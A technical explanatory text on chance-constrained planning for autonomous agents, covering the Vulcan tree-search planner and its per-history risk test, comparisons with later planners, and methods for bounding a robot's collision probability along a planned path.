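Let g(h) be the total reward of a history h, and write E[·] for the average over all the histories a policy may produce, including the failed ones. Let f be any function of histories with E[f] ≤ E[g]. Ayton and Williams prove that if

ser(h) ≤ Δ(f(h))

for every history the policy can produce, then

er(s0,π) ≤ Δ(E[g]),

which is the limit that the designer wanted for the policy. The proof is a chain of four steps:

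1. er(s0,π) = E[ser], by the second lemma.
2. E[ser] ≤ E[Δ(f)], because the check holds for every history.
3. E[Δ(f)] ≤ Δ(E[f]), because Δ is concave.
4. Δ(E[f]) ≤ Δ(E[g]), because E[f] ≤ E[g] and Δ never decreases.

The third step is Jensen's inequality: for a concave function, the average of its values is at most its value at the average. The theorem fails without concavity. Suppose an agent reaches one of two states with equal probability. One has an expected reward of 0 and no risk, and the other has an expected reward of 20 and a failure probability of 0.074, which is a ser of 0.08. Let f be the expected reward in the state the agent reaches, and let Δ(x) = 0.0002x², which curves upward. The permitted risks at rewards of 0 and 20 are 0 and 0.08, so both histories pass. But the policy as a whole has an expected reward of 10, where the permitted risk is only 0.02, and it fails with probability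 0.037.

Failed histories always pass the check, because their ser is 0 and Δ is never negative. Ayton and Williams set their ser to 0 so that a policy could take a big risk early for a large reward later. A robot that crashes on its first move has earned nothing, so under Δ(x) = 0.004x its history would have a limit of 0. If failed histories had a positive score, that history would exceed its limit and rule out every policy with a risky first move. Safe histories get a higher score as a result, because they have to account for the failed ones.

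If the limit is fixed, the planner can avoid that drawback. The policy's failure probability is a weighted average of 1 − P(h), with weights p(h)/P(h) that add up to 1. So if 1 − P(h) ≤ Δ for every safe history, the policy's failure probability is at most Δ. Requiring ser(h) ≤ Δ is slightly stricter, because it is equivalent to 1 − P(h) ≤ Δ/(1 + Δ). The waiting policy has a failure probability of 0.0249, which is acceptable under a fixed limit of 0.03. Its two safe histories have sequence failure probabilities of 0.0298 and 0.02, both below the limit, but the ser of the clear route is 0.0307, so the ser check rejects the policy.

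The plain check is no longer reliable when the limit depends on reward. Suppose an agent takes an action with a risk of 0.1 and no reward, then collects a certain reward of 10 if it survives. Let Δ(x) = 0.01x. The policy's expected reward is 9, so its permitted risk is 0.09, and its actual risk of 0.1 is too high. But its one safe history has a reward of 10 and a permitted risk of 0.1. The sequence failure probability equals that limit, so the plain check wrongly accepts the policy. The ser is 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.111, which exceeds the limit, so the ser check correctly rejects it. Dividing by P(h) corrects for safe runs having higher rewards than the average run.

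The theorem removes the coupling between branches. If the risk of going from clear rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the scores of squeezing and waiting in narrow would stay the same, and a planner could still choose between them by reward alone. Other planners track the risk in the rest of the run. In *ConstrainedZero*, Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to estimate p′, the failure probability from the next step onward, and combine it with the immediate risk p as p + (1 − p)p′. For a robot that will squeeze whenever it reaches narrow, p′ after a safe crossing averages 0.055, and the formula gives 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.055 = 0.0739. A planner can then compare the actual risk with the limit, but the estimate for crossing is right only if it reflects what the robot will actually do later.

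### Which reward a history should count

The function f determines how much risk each history may carry. Ayton and Williams advise against the obvious choice, f = g, where g is the reward that the history actually collects, because an unlucky outcome with a low reward can disqualify a good action.

For example, suppose an action has an immediate risk of 0.01, earns 10 with probability 0.98, and safely earns nothing with probability 0.01. Let Δ(x) = 0.004x. The expected reward is 9.8, so the permitted risk is 0.039, nearly four times the actual risk. Both safe histories have a ser of 0.0101. The one that earns 10 has a limit of 0.04 and passes, but the one that earns nothing has a limit of 0 and does not. A planner using f = g would delete the action because of an outcome with probability 0.01.

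Ayton and Williams instead give each history the average reward of the actions it contains:

f(h) = Σ γ^t · E[R(s_t,a_t,S_{t+1})].

R is the reward for a move, S_{t+1} is the random next state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. In the example, both safe histories now count as earning 9.8, so both pass. This f has the same average as g, so the last step of the proof adds no slack. The planner has to evaluate the reward of every possible outcome of an action instead of only the one that occurred, which can take a lot of computation, but it can still do so from the history alone.

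The averaging covers the outcomes of each action separately, so a history that leads to a poor state still gets a low limit. Suppose the robot earns 10 for a successful "go" from clear and 4 for waiting in narrow, and let Δ(x) = 0.004x. The waiting policy is acceptable because its expected reward of 6.81 permits a risk of 0.0272, and it fails with probability 0.0249. But the history in which the robot waits has f = 4, which gives a limit of 0.016, and the check rejects it because its ser is 0.0204, although the only risk in that history is the crossing. Setting f to the expected reward of the whole policy would solve the problem, but the planner would need to know the whole policy before it could check any history.

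### Safe policies that fail the check

Passing the check is sufficient but not necessary for a policy to meet its limit. The squeezing policy has a failure probability of 0.0739, which meets a fixed limit of 0.08, but the history with the squeeze fails the check because its ser is 0.1338. A planner that relies on the check has to make the robot wait, so the narrow branch contributes 1.96 to the expected reward instead of 4.41. The squeeze would pass only if the limit were at least 0.1338, almost twice the policy's failure probability.

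The score of a history doesn't depend on how likely the history is. If only 1% of the robots that survived the crossing ended up in narrow, squeezing there would add less than 0.001 to the policy's failure probability, for a total of 0.0307, but the ser of the squeeze history would still be 0.1338. For the same reason, tossing a coin to decide whether to squeeze doesn't lower the score, because a policy that squeezes on even one visit in a thousand can still produce that history.

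Some designers might welcome this strictness. Zhitnikov and Indelman criticize ordinary chance constraints for averaging over very different situations. In their example, the required probability of safety is 0.7, and the agent may receive any of three equally likely observations. After one of them, it is safe with probability 0.1, and after either of the others, it is certain to be safe. The average is 0.7, so the constraint allows the policy, even though the agent is in extreme danger a third of the time. In a comparable MDP with three possible states that have these probabilities of safety, the ser of the dangerous route would be 9, and the check would reject the policy.

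Ayton and Williams measured how much the check reduces reward in a game where a player repeatedly chooses among three slot machines with uncertain payouts. The machines have failure risks of 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.0015 per play, and a failure ends the game. The player can also stop early for a modest guaranteed payment. Ayton and Williams set Δ(x) = 0.002x. In games of two plays, the best policy that passes the check had the same expected reward as the best deterministic policy within the limit. In games of three to eight plays, its expected reward was 2.2% to 3.3% lower.

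They then fixed the game at four plays and varied the slope of Δ from 0.0005 to 0.003. Where the check caused any loss, the loss averaged 4.45%, and it exceeded 6% only in small parts of the range. It was largest just before a better policy passed the check, because the true optimum kept improving as the limit loosened while the checked policy stayed the same. The machines' risks are all small and similar, which probably keeps the losses low. The robot's risks vary much more, and at a limit of 0.08 it loses more than half the reward from the narrow branch.

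## Vulcan, a planner that checks each sequence separately

When each history has its own test, the best action in one state doesn't depend on the risks taken on other branches. A planner can treat the problem almost like an ordinary MDP. It discards any action that can lead to a failed test, then chooses the remaining action with the highest expected reward in each state. Ayton and Williams built two planners that work this way. VulcanFS examines every history. Vulcan is meant for problems too large to search in full, so it samples histories instead. Both return deterministic policies.

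### Searching every history

VulcanFS starts from the first state and follows every action and every outcome until the run ends. It then compares ser(h) with the history's limit, Δ(f(h)). A history that passes gets a value of 0, because no reward remains to be earned, and one that doesn't gets −∞. At every earlier point, the value of an action a is

Q(h,a) = Σ p(s′) · [R(s,a,s′) + γ · V(h′)],

where V(h′) is the value of the best action after h′, and failure states have a value of 0. An average that includes −∞ is itself −∞, however unlikely the bad outcome is. The planner therefore never chooses an action that might leave it with no acceptable way to continue.

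With a fixed limit of 0.05, the robot at the crossing has to wait in narrow, because squeezing gives a ser of 0.1338 and waiting gives 0.0204. With a limit of 0.03, the route through clear fails the test too. The robot has no other action in clear, so crossing also gets a value of −∞ and VulcanFS finds no solution, even though the waiting policy would have met the limit.

VulcanFS has the advantage of checking each history only once, without comparing whole policies. With two actions per state, two outcomes per action and five steps, there are 1,024 full-length histories but about two billion deterministic policies.

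If the limit is fixed, a planner could also reject a history as soon as its ser exceeds the limit, since later actions can't lower the ser. This doesn't work if the limit rises with reward, because a history that is over its limit halfway through may still gain enough reward to end up within it.

### Sampling the promising histories

Monte Carlo tree search simulates one run at a time, stores the results in a tree, and spends more of its simulations on actions that have done well so far. Vulcan uses a version called UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in 2006. UCT tries every action once, and then picks the action with the highest

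Q̃(h,a) + c · √(log N(h) / N(h,a)).

Here Q̃(h,a) is the current estimate of the reward from taking a and acting well afterwards, N(h) is the number of samples that have passed through h, and N(h,a) is the number of those that took a. The constant c controls how much the search favors actions it has rarely tried. Suppose c = 1, and one action has an estimate of 0.6 after 90 samples while another has 0.4 after 10. Their scores are 0.83 and 1.08, so UCT tries the second action next, since its low estimate may be due to chance.

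Ayton and Williams adapt UCT to a chance constraint by adding the ser test at the end of each simulated run. If the history fails the test, Vulcan deletes its last action and tries another from the same point. If no actions remain there, it deletes the action that led to that point, and so on back up the tree. For the robot with a limit of 0.05, Vulcan deletes the squeeze after the first sample that includes it, and the robot has to wait in every later sample that reaches narrow.

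Vulcan also corrects its sample counts when it deletes an action. Suppose an action has passed the test in 50 samples, but the next sample reaches a rare outcome from which no further action passes. Vulcan then deletes the original action and subtracts its 50 samples from the totals further up the search tree. Otherwise, those samples would keep affecting the search, since Q̃ weights each outcome by how often it has been sampled. The remaining counts cover only histories the planner may use, so Ayton and Williams can apply known results on how quickly UCT converges.

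In *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) do something similar for robots that can't observe their own state. They remove the contribution of deleted actions from the values stored in the tree, and they attribute their planner's better actions, compared with the baseline, to this step.

Vulcan also uses memory differently from most tree searches. A standard search adds one new state to the tree per simulation and keeps only the total reward from the rest of the run. Vulcan keeps every state it visits, because in the problems it was designed for, computing a reward or a collision risk may take much longer than looking it up.

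### What holds when the search stops early

Given enough samples, Vulcan converges to the policy that VulcanFS would return. If it runs out of time first, it may not have sampled every outcome of the chosen actions, and one of the missing outcomes might break the limit. Vulcan finishes with a step called cleanup, which goes through the chosen policy and tests every immediate outcome that the search hasn't sampled, using the risk and reward up to that point. If an outcome fails, Vulcan deletes the action that led to it and switches to the next best action in the same state.

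Cleanup doesn't reconsider choices higher up the tree, even if the deletion has made another option look better. Ayton and Williams designed it this way so that it would finish quickly. They also point out that the search has probably taken many samples near the deleted action, so staying in that part of the tree gives a more thoroughly explored policy.

After cleanup, the theorem from the previous section applies as if the run ended where exploration stopped. The probability of failing within the explored part is at most the value of Δ at the expected reward within that part. The theorem guarantees nothing about what happens afterwards, not even that an acceptable action exists.

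Suppose the limit is 0.05, the robot can't wait in narrow and has to squeeze, and the search stops when it has sampled only the route through clear. Cleanup tests the history in which the robot crosses and arrives in narrow, and it passes with a ser of 0.0204. Vulcan then returns a policy that crosses, goes if it reaches clear, and has no instruction for narrow. The actions in this policy have a failure probability of 0.0249, but a robot that follows it and then squeezes when it arrives in narrow fails with probability 0.0739. With more time, Vulcan would have rejected the squeeze, then the crossing, and reported that it found no solution.

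Ayton and Williams argue that this gap matters less than it might seem, because likely outcomes get the most samples and the unexplored ones seldom occur. Their argument is more reassuring about reward than about safety. One of their tests limits the failure probability to 0.0125, and unexplored branches with a combined probability of 0.01 could account for most of that.

Cleanup can also be too strict when the limit rises with reward. A vehicle may take a risk early for a reward that comes later. Because cleanup counts only the reward earned so far, it may delete an action that would be allowed based on the reward from the full history.

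### The slot-machine tests

Ayton and Williams measured speed with the slot-machine game described earlier. In games of two to eight plays, using the local test reduced the reward by between 0 and 3.3% of the best possible. One machine pays 0 or 1, another 0.2 or 0.5, and the third 0.4 or 0.6. Stopping pays 0.25 for each remaining play. The player doesn't know how often each machine gives its higher payout, but starts with two candidate values for each and updates their probabilities after every play. The best next move therefore depends on earlier results.

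The comparison of VulcanFS with linear programming included the time needed to set up each program as well as to solve it. In games of six plays, VulcanFS was about 600 times faster than mixed-integer programming for deterministic policies when every history counted as a separate state. In the comparison most favorable to linear programming, which allowed randomization and merged identical states, VulcanFS was still over 50 times faster.

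With nine plays, none of the linear-programming methods finished within two hours, while VulcanFS took about 18 minutes. After one minute, Vulcan's reward was within 0.08% of VulcanFS's on average, and 90% of its runs had found the same policy as VulcanFS.

Vulcan's running time was closer to that of RAO*, a search method guided by an upper bound on the reward still to come and a lower bound on the risk. Both bounds are easy to find in this game. For the risk, Ayton and Williams used the immediate risk of the next play, which is the best possible lower bound because the player can always stop safely afterwards. RAO* was about twice as fast in games of up to seven plays, although the difference was at most a second. The two took similar times with eight plays, and Vulcan was about twice as fast with nine.

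With ten plays and a fixed limit of 0.0125, RAO* needed 3,515.9 seconds to find the optimal policy. Ayton and Williams ran Vulcan 100 times at each of a range of time limits. At 310 seconds, it always returned a complete policy, meaning one with an action for every history the policy could reach, and the average reward was 1.2% below the optimum. That makes Vulcan 11.3 times faster, but this ratio comes from one game at one size and was changing quickly as the game got longer.

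The ten-play test also showed that Vulcan can overstate the reward when it has little time. An ordinary tree search usually finds a better policy with more time, but Vulcan's average reported reward sometimes fell as it ran for longer, because its early policies included actions that the test had not yet rejected. A high reported reward from a short run may therefore come from a policy that isn't allowed.

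### A vehicle among obstacles

The second set of tests more closely resembled the underwater vehicle problem that motivated the work. A simulated vehicle makes nine moves on a grid, each to one of eight neighboring points, and takes a measurement at each stop. It earns the measured value the first time it visits a point. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes nearby places tend to have similar values, predicts the measurements and is updated after each one. As in the Europa example, the vehicle's position becomes less certain with every move.

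Ayton and Williams represented each measurement by four possible values. Eight moves with four outcomes each, over nine steps, give 32^9, or about 3.5 × 10^13, histories. They ran Vulcan for 180 seconds with the limit

Δ(x) = (1 − exp(−0.4x)) · (0.015 + 0.001x),

which is zero when the expected reward is zero and about 0.025 when it is 10. They chose the settings so that a narrow gap between two obstacles would be worth the risk only sometimes.

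In the policy that Vulcan found, the vehicle went through the gap after high readings and turned away after low ones. In one case it went through despite poor readings near the gap, because it had already collected enough reward to justify the risk. In others, it turned away from the obstacles altogether after a low first reading.

The task is easier than the number of histories suggests, because a deterministic policy fixes the move after each measurement and so can produce only 4^9, or about 262,000, of them. The search still has to find a good set, but it can ignore nearly all the rest. Ayton and Williams had no exact solution to compare with here, so the test shows that Vulcan can behave sensibly in a large problem, but not how much reward it gave up.

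### Problems that suit Vulcan badly

Because ser ignores how likely a history is, a single unlikely history can make Vulcan delete a good action. If the robot had to squeeze whenever it reached narrow, a limit of 0.05 would make Vulcan delete the squeeze and then the crossing, leaving the robot with no actions, even if only one robot in 10,000 reached narrow.

A safe way to stop in every state would prevent much of this damage. The slot-machine game has one, which may partly explain why the losses there were so small. But stopping doesn't always help, because a history that has already used up its allowance will fail the test even if the agent takes no further risks.

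Ayton and Williams also don't expect Vulcan to do well when a problem has few states, many loops and a long horizon. A 50-step problem with ten states, two actions and two outcomes per action has about 10^30 histories, but a linear program with one variable for each state, action and time step would need only 1,000 variables. Vulcan would treat two visits to the same state as unrelated if the agent had arrived by different routes.

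Other planners take advantage of repeated states. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) includes a chance-constrained variant that uses the negative logarithms of probabilities as edge weights. Adding the weights along a route then replaces multiplying its probabilities, so the planner can use a shortest-path algorithm instead of listing every route.

### Later planners

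Ayton and colleagues returned to the exploration problem in 2019. In the original test, the guarantee applied to a model with four possible readings per stop, but a real instrument can return any value. Their new planner solves a series of approximate problems and replans in a way that guarantees the policy the vehicle actually follows stays within the limit, without planning for every measurement in advance. Ayton's doctoral thesis, *Query-Driven Adaptive Sampling* (2022), applies the same approach to policies with many actions and continuous observations. In both, the limit still rises with reward.

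Carpin's robots must reach their destination before their energy runs out, and their remaining energy can take any value. Carpin objects that Vulcan needs discrete states because it stores every history. Carpin's planner instead stores two estimates for each action, the reward Q and the failure probability F, and replaces the first term of the UCT formula with Q · (1 − F). This steers the search toward the safer of two equally rewarding actions. The planner then chooses the most rewarding action whose F is within the limit.

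In Carpin's tests, this planner usually earned about 90% or more of the reward of a mixed-integer program that had up to ten minutes per problem, and it had a lower failure rate in 13 of 16 cases. On standard routing problems with 16 to 70 locations, it earned at least 72% as much reward as the program and was at least 50 times faster. But F comes from simulation, so a planner can accept a path that is too risky. With 100 simulated runs and a 5% failure limit, a path that fails 8% of the time would pass about 18% of the time. Vulcan avoids this kind of error because it calculates ser exactly from known risks.

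Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023) argue in *C-MCTS* that noisy cost estimates made earlier planners too cautious. They train a separate "safety critic" before deployment and use it to cut unsafe branches from the search. Their planner earned more reward by operating closer to the cost limit, and exceeded the limit less often when the real environment differed from the planner's model.

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, criticize Vulcan for excluding randomized policies, which can achieve a higher reward within the same risk limit. Their planner, RAlph, builds a small tree by sampling, uses a learned predictor to estimate the reward and risk beyond it, and solves a linear program over the tree to decide how to randomize.

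RAlph then has to calculate how much risk remains after each move. In one example, the limit is 0.6 and the agent takes an action that fails half the time. If the agent survives, the limit for the rest of the run is (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.2. Vulcan doesn't need this calculation because each history has its own limit from the start.

RAlph handled a maze with about 6.5 million states. In a random walk with a limit of 0.05, it failed in 3.5% of runs, compared with 23.4% for RAMCP, an earlier planner by Chatterjee and colleagues. Brázdil and colleagues acknowledge that RAlph has no formal guarantee because its predictor is learned.

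In *Threshold UCT*, Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024) found that RAMCP sometimes updates the remaining limit incorrectly, letting it grow until the planner in effect ignores it. Their planner stores a curve at each point in the tree showing the most reward available for each level of expected cost. It uses these curves to choose actions and divide the remaining limit among possible outcomes. With accurate curves and a limit of 0.05, the robot would arrive in narrow with a remaining limit of 0.0512. It would then squeeze about half the time, as it does under linear programming, whereas Vulcan would always make it wait.

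Threshold UCT limits expected cost, but in one of its test tasks a fatal trap has a cost of 1 and ends the run, so the expected cost equals the failure probability. The larger maps in that task had about 10^17 states, and a delivery task based on Manhattan traffic had about 10^21. In 2018, Ayton and Williams could claim to have solved problems orders of magnitude larger than anyone else had without a heuristic. Threshold UCT has since handled much larger problems, although it plans one move at a time, whereas Vulcan produces a whole policy.

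On the large maps with a limit above zero, Threshold UCT met the limit in 80% to 100% of the test settings, while RAMCP met it in at most half. With enough simulations per move, Threshold UCT is guaranteed to keep the expected cost within any small margin above the limit, chosen in advance. Neither Kurečka and colleagues nor Brázdil and colleagues tested Vulcan, so it is unknown how much reward it would lose on these problems.

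Some recent tree searches measure risk differently. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) sets no limit and maximizes a score that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) uses the average loss over the worst runs, such as the worst 10%. If every failed run has a loss of 1 and every other run has a loss of 0, the average over the worst 10% is ten times the failure probability, up to a maximum of 1. The measure therefore adds information beyond the failure probability only when some failures are worse than others.

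## Failure probability of a planned path in continuous space

Vulcan takes the immediate risk of each action as an input. When a vehicle's exact position is uncertain, calculating that risk requires a position estimate and a map of the obstacles. Robotics researchers often study a simpler case than a full policy, estimating how likely a robot is to hit something given a planned path and a fixed sequence of controls.

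### The risk at one step

Most methods describe the robot's position at each step as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centered on the planned position. Patil, van den Berg and Alterovitz (2012), in *Estimating Probability of Collision for Safe Motion Planning*, calculate these distributions before the robot moves. They assume the robot will take noisy measurements and steer back toward the plan, so the spread of each distribution accounts for these corrections.

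If an obstacle has a straight edge, only the error at right angles to that edge matters. Let d be the distance from the planned position to the edge, and σ the standard deviation of the error in that direction. The probability of collision at that step is

p = 1 − Φ(d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. With a standard deviation of 10 cm, a wall 16.4 cm away gives a risk of 0.05, and a wall 23.3 cm away gives 0.01.

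For an obstacle with a more complicated shape, a planner can draw a straight line in front of it and count everything beyond the line as blocked, which can only raise the estimated risk. Patil and colleagues draw the line at the nearest obstacle point, discard the obstacles behind it, and repeat until none are left. They measure distance relative to the uncertainty in each direction. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) uses the same approximation for a robot among pedestrians, with one line for each place a person might be. For robots and obstacles shaped like ellipsoids, *Exact and Bounded Collision Probability for Motion Planning under Gaussian Uncertainty* (2021) gives the exact risk at one step as an infinite series, along with an upper bound that is faster to compute.

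### Adding and multiplying the steps

Suppose the robot has a 0.05 risk of collision at each of two steps. Boole's inequality, the rule behind Wang and Gros's per-step limits, bounds the probability of at least one collision by the sum, 0.10. Another common method treats the steps as independent and multiplies the probabilities of avoiding a collision, which gives a collision probability of 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975.

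The true failure probability can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.10. Suppose the robot's sideways error comes entirely from a misjudged starting position, so it is the same at both steps. If the robot passes two walls on its left, each 16.4 cm away, any error large enough to make it hit the first would also make it hit the second, and the overall risk is 0.05. If the second wall is on the right instead, no error can make the robot hit both, and the risk is 0.10.

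The product is therefore not a bound. Patil and colleagues describe the independence assumption as overly conservative, which is right for two walls on the same side. But Patil and Tanaka (2021) point out in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* that it can also underestimate the risk, as it does for walls on opposite sides. The product was exact in an MDP because each immediate risk was conditional on the agent being in a particular safe state. Here, 0.05 is the risk at the second step averaged over all robots, including those that hit the first wall.

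Both methods become less accurate as the planner checks more points along the path. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, note that under a Gaussian model every point on a path has a risk of at least some small ε. With k points, the sum is at least kε, so it grows without limit as k increases, and the product estimate approaches 1. In one of their tests, the true risk was 1.01%, but the sum gave 22.67% and the product 20.35%. With either estimate, a planner with a 1% limit would have rejected the path, even though its true risk was almost exactly at the limit.

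### Removing the robots that have already crashed

The exact formula multiplies conditional chances of survival:

P(collision) = 1 − ∏ P(safe at step t | safe at all earlier steps).

Patil and colleagues estimate these by truncating the distribution, which means cutting off the part that lies inside an obstacle. They then replace the rest with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, move it forward to the next step, and repeat.

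For a single wall, let α = d/σ and let λ be the standard normal density at α divided by Φ(α). The survivors' mean is σλ farther from the wall, and their variance is σ²(1 − αλ − λ²). The paper's formulas have plus signs before the λ and αλ terms, and the first of these would move the mean toward the wall. After the first wall in the example, the mean shifts 1.1 cm to the right and the standard deviation falls from 10 cm to 9 cm.

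The survivors' true distribution ends at the wall, but the new Gaussian has a tail past it. If the second wall is also on the left, the method gives the survivors a 0.026 risk of hitting it, although their true risk is zero. If the second wall is on the right, the method gives a risk of 0.044, but the correct value is 0.05/0.95 = 0.053.

| Estimate of the overall risk | Both walls on the left | One wall on each side |
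|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
| Truncation | 0.074 | 0.092 |
| Truth | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Patil and colleagues say their estimates are conservative, and the cases they show in detail support this. For a simulated car, the method estimated a failure probability of 68.9%, against 67.3% in a million simulated runs. For a flexible medical needle, it estimated 54.5%, against 52.4%. Over 100 plans for the car, the mean error was 3.0%, compared with 28.0% for a method that used the untruncated distributions. The calculation took milliseconds.

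Those detailed cases all had collision risks above 40%, far higher than a designer would normally accept. Janson and colleagues also tested truncation on safer paths, where it gave 2.04% for the path with a true risk of 1.01%. On another set of paths, it averaged 0.59% when the true average was 0.66%, so truncation can overestimate or underestimate low risks too.

### Subtracting the overlaps

The sum is too high because it counts a robot again at every step where it would be inside an obstacle. Hunter's inequality corrects for some of this double counting and still gives an upper bound. In its simplest form, it subtracts the probability of being in collision at both of two neighboring steps:

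P(collision) ≤ Σ p_t − Σ p_{t−1,t}.

This is exact for two steps. It is also exact for the car with the misaligned sensor, where the plain sum was 50. Subtracting the 999 overlaps of 0.05 leaves the true value, 0.05.

Patil and Tanaka tried these bounds on 100 randomly generated paths and compared them with 100,000 simulated runs of each path. Boole's bound had a mean absolute error of 40.59%. Subtracting the overlaps of neighboring steps reduced the error to 10.25%, and choosing the best set of pairs to subtract reduced it to 8.63%. The neighboring-steps version took 0.18 seconds per path, while the simulations took 47 seconds. It is still a sum over time steps, so a planner can use it in place of Boole's bound while searching for a path.

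### Dividing a limit among the steps

Wang and Gros's formula divides the limit for the whole path, Δ, equally among the steps. Boole's inequality also allows unequal shares, as long as they add up to no more than Δ.

*Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ono and Williams, 2008) treats Δ as a total that the planner can divide among the steps, giving more to those where it helps most. Each step's share determines its safety margin, which is the distance the planned position must keep from the wall, and a larger share allows a smaller margin.

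Suppose a path has ten steps, a limit of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 10 cm at every step. Dividing the limit equally gives each step 0.002, which requires a margin of 28.8 cm. The shortest route passes close to a corner at one step and stays at least 40 cm from any wall at the other nine. Those nine steps together need at most 0.0003 of the total 0.02. If the corner step gets the remaining 0.0197, its margin falls to 20.6 cm, so the robot can pass 8 cm closer with the same guarantee for the whole path.

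Ono and Williams's algorithm finds such a division by starting with equal shares and planning the best path. Where the path stays farther from a wall than the required margin, the algorithm takes back part of the unused risk. It divides that risk among the walls where the margin limits the path, then plans again. Each new path is at least as good as the last, although the final division may not be the best one.

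The first round has to produce a path, and in tight spaces it may fail. Suppose the robot in the example must go through a 50 cm gap between two walls. With equal shares, each wall gets 0.001 and needs a margin of 30.9 cm, so no path fits. If the gap gets nearly the whole budget, each margin is 23.3 cm and the robot can go through. The algorithm would never find this path if it started with equal shares.

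Ono and Williams tested the algorithm on 237 random problems with a failure probability limit of 0.05. The resulting plans failed with an average probability of 0.0378, about a quarter below the limit. The algorithm took 0.33 seconds on average. A sampling-based planner took 212 seconds, and its plans had slightly higher (worse) objective values. An older method that used a much looser bound was faster than either, but its plans had objective values almost four times as high and hardly ever failed.

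A large overestimate of the risk often changes the path relatively little, because Gaussian tails fall off quickly. Janson and colleagues point out that reducing a risk from 0.1% to 0.01% takes only about 20% more distance from obstacles. The effect is much larger if the extra distance closes off a passage and forces the robot to take another route.

Planners still use both kinds of division. *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) uses equal shares and describes them as the standard approximation, while *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) adjusts the shares as the system runs. In *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026), a planner divided a total allowance of 0.22 among four steps. When the later steps got larger shares, its control input averaged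 0.349 and the mean violation probability was 0.017, less than a tenth of the allowance. Reversing the shares reduced these figures to 0.237 and 0.0025.

### Simulating the whole path

A Monte Carlo estimate avoids having to combine the collision probabilities of individual steps. The planner simulates the robot following the path many times, with random errors, and counts the runs that hit something. Each run includes the dependence between its steps.

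Collisions on a good path are rare, so estimating their probability accurately takes many simulated runs. If the true risk is 1%, the estimate is still typically off by about 0.1 percentage points after 10,000 runs. Janson and colleagues reduce the number of runs needed with two techniques. The first is importance sampling. They find the obstacle points that the robot is most likely to hit and shift the simulated errors so that many runs head toward them. They then reweight the collisions to correct for the shift.

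The second technique, called control variates, uses the same sum that was a poor estimate of the risk. In each simulated run, the planner counts how many times the robot crosses the straight lines that stand in for obstacles. The average count over all possible runs is the sum of the individual crossing probabilities, which the planner can calculate. If the simulated runs average more crossings than this, they probably have too many collisions as well, so the planner lowers its estimate. The crossing count and actual collisions had a correlation of about 0.8, so control variates alone would remove about 64% of the variance.

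Their planner then searches for a path with the desired risk. It enlarges the obstacles, finds the best path around them, and estimates the path's collision probability with the obstacles at their true size. It then enlarges the obstacles further if the risk is too high or shrinks them if the risk is too low. In most tests the search took 5 to 10 seconds, excluding calculations that could be done in advance.

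*Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (Schmerling and Pavone, 2016) extends the method to more realistic motion and shapes. In its airplane simulation, the collision risk was about 0.4%, and the most likely collisions included a wing strike at one step and a wing or stabilizer strike at the next. These collisions overlap heavily, so the method adjusts how often it simulates each one as results come in. It also draws some runs from the original distribution, in case there are collisions that nobody anticipated. With 1,000 runs, the standard error was 0.043 percentage points, compared with 0.209 for ordinary simulation, which would need about 24 times as many runs to match it.

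A Monte Carlo estimate may be too low by chance. Unlike the sum, the product and truncation, it comes with a confidence interval, but only the sum is never below the risk at the points checked.

### Collisions between the checks

A robot can be clear of an obstacle at every step the planner checks and still hit it between steps. By Boole's inequality, the sum of the collision probabilities at the checked steps is an upper bound on the risk at those steps only, so even this sum can underestimate the risk of the whole path.

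Patil and Tanaka (2022), in *Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, study a robot whose position error follows Brownian motion, meaning that it drifts at random with no correction. Suppose the robot could pass through a wall. If it reaches the wall before a given time, it is equally likely to be on either side at that time. The probability of touching the wall by then is therefore twice the probability of being beyond it at that time, a result known as the reflection principle.

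Suppose the robot travels parallel to a wall, and its risk of being beyond the wall is 0.01 halfway and 0.05 at the end. Boole's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 on the risk at these two moments. The true risk of crossing the wall at any time during the journey is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10.

An earlier method doubled the risk at every checked moment and added the results, which gives a valid but loose bound of 0.12. Patil and Tanaka calculate the exact risk of crossing a straight boundary during each interval. They tighten the bound further by using Hunter's inequality to subtract overlaps between intervals. For the two intervals here, subtracting the full overlap would give exactly 0.10.

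Recent tests suggest that the gaps between steps matter in practice. *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (2026) compares a planner that models motion continuously with a discrete-step version. The discrete version systematically broke its limits when checked at intermediate moments. In *RADIUS* (2023), Liu, Adu and colleagues handle the problem for self-driving cars by calculating in advance all the places the car could occupy during each short interval. During driving, the planner computes an upper bound on the probability that an obstacle is in one of those places. The obstacle's position doesn't have to follow a Gaussian distribution.

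In car racing, *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) finds Boole-type bounds so conservative that they prevent overtaking. It instead models collisions as random events whose rate changes continuously over time. Such models normally assume that separate intervals are independent, so the estimated collision risk, like the product, may be too low.

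### Bounds for the whole path

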